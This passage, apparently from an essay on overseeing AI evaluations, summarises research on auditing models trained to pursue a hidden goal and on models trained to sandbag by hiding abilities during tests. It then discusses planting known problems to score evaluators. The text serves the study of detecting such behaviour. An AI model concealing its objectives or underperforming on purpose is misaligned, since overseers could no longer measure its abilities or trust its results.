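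Researchers have planted problems in AI models too. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could also examine the model's inner workings and training data, while the fourth could only query it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and a team of experts could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones.

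A clerk could score exercises like these, because whoever plants the problem records the answer in advance. The overseer could use the results to choose between evaluators, or to estimate the share of dangerous models that an evaluator's test would catch. The overseer can plant simple errors itself, such as a missing run or a changed total, but it needs an expert to plant an unsuitable task or train a deceptive model. That expert can make the exercise too easy, through carelessness or to help a friend. To reduce this risk, the overseer could have competing teams plant problems for one another, since each team would want its rivals to fail. But a team that finds every planted problem could still miss a kind of danger that none of the teams has thought of.
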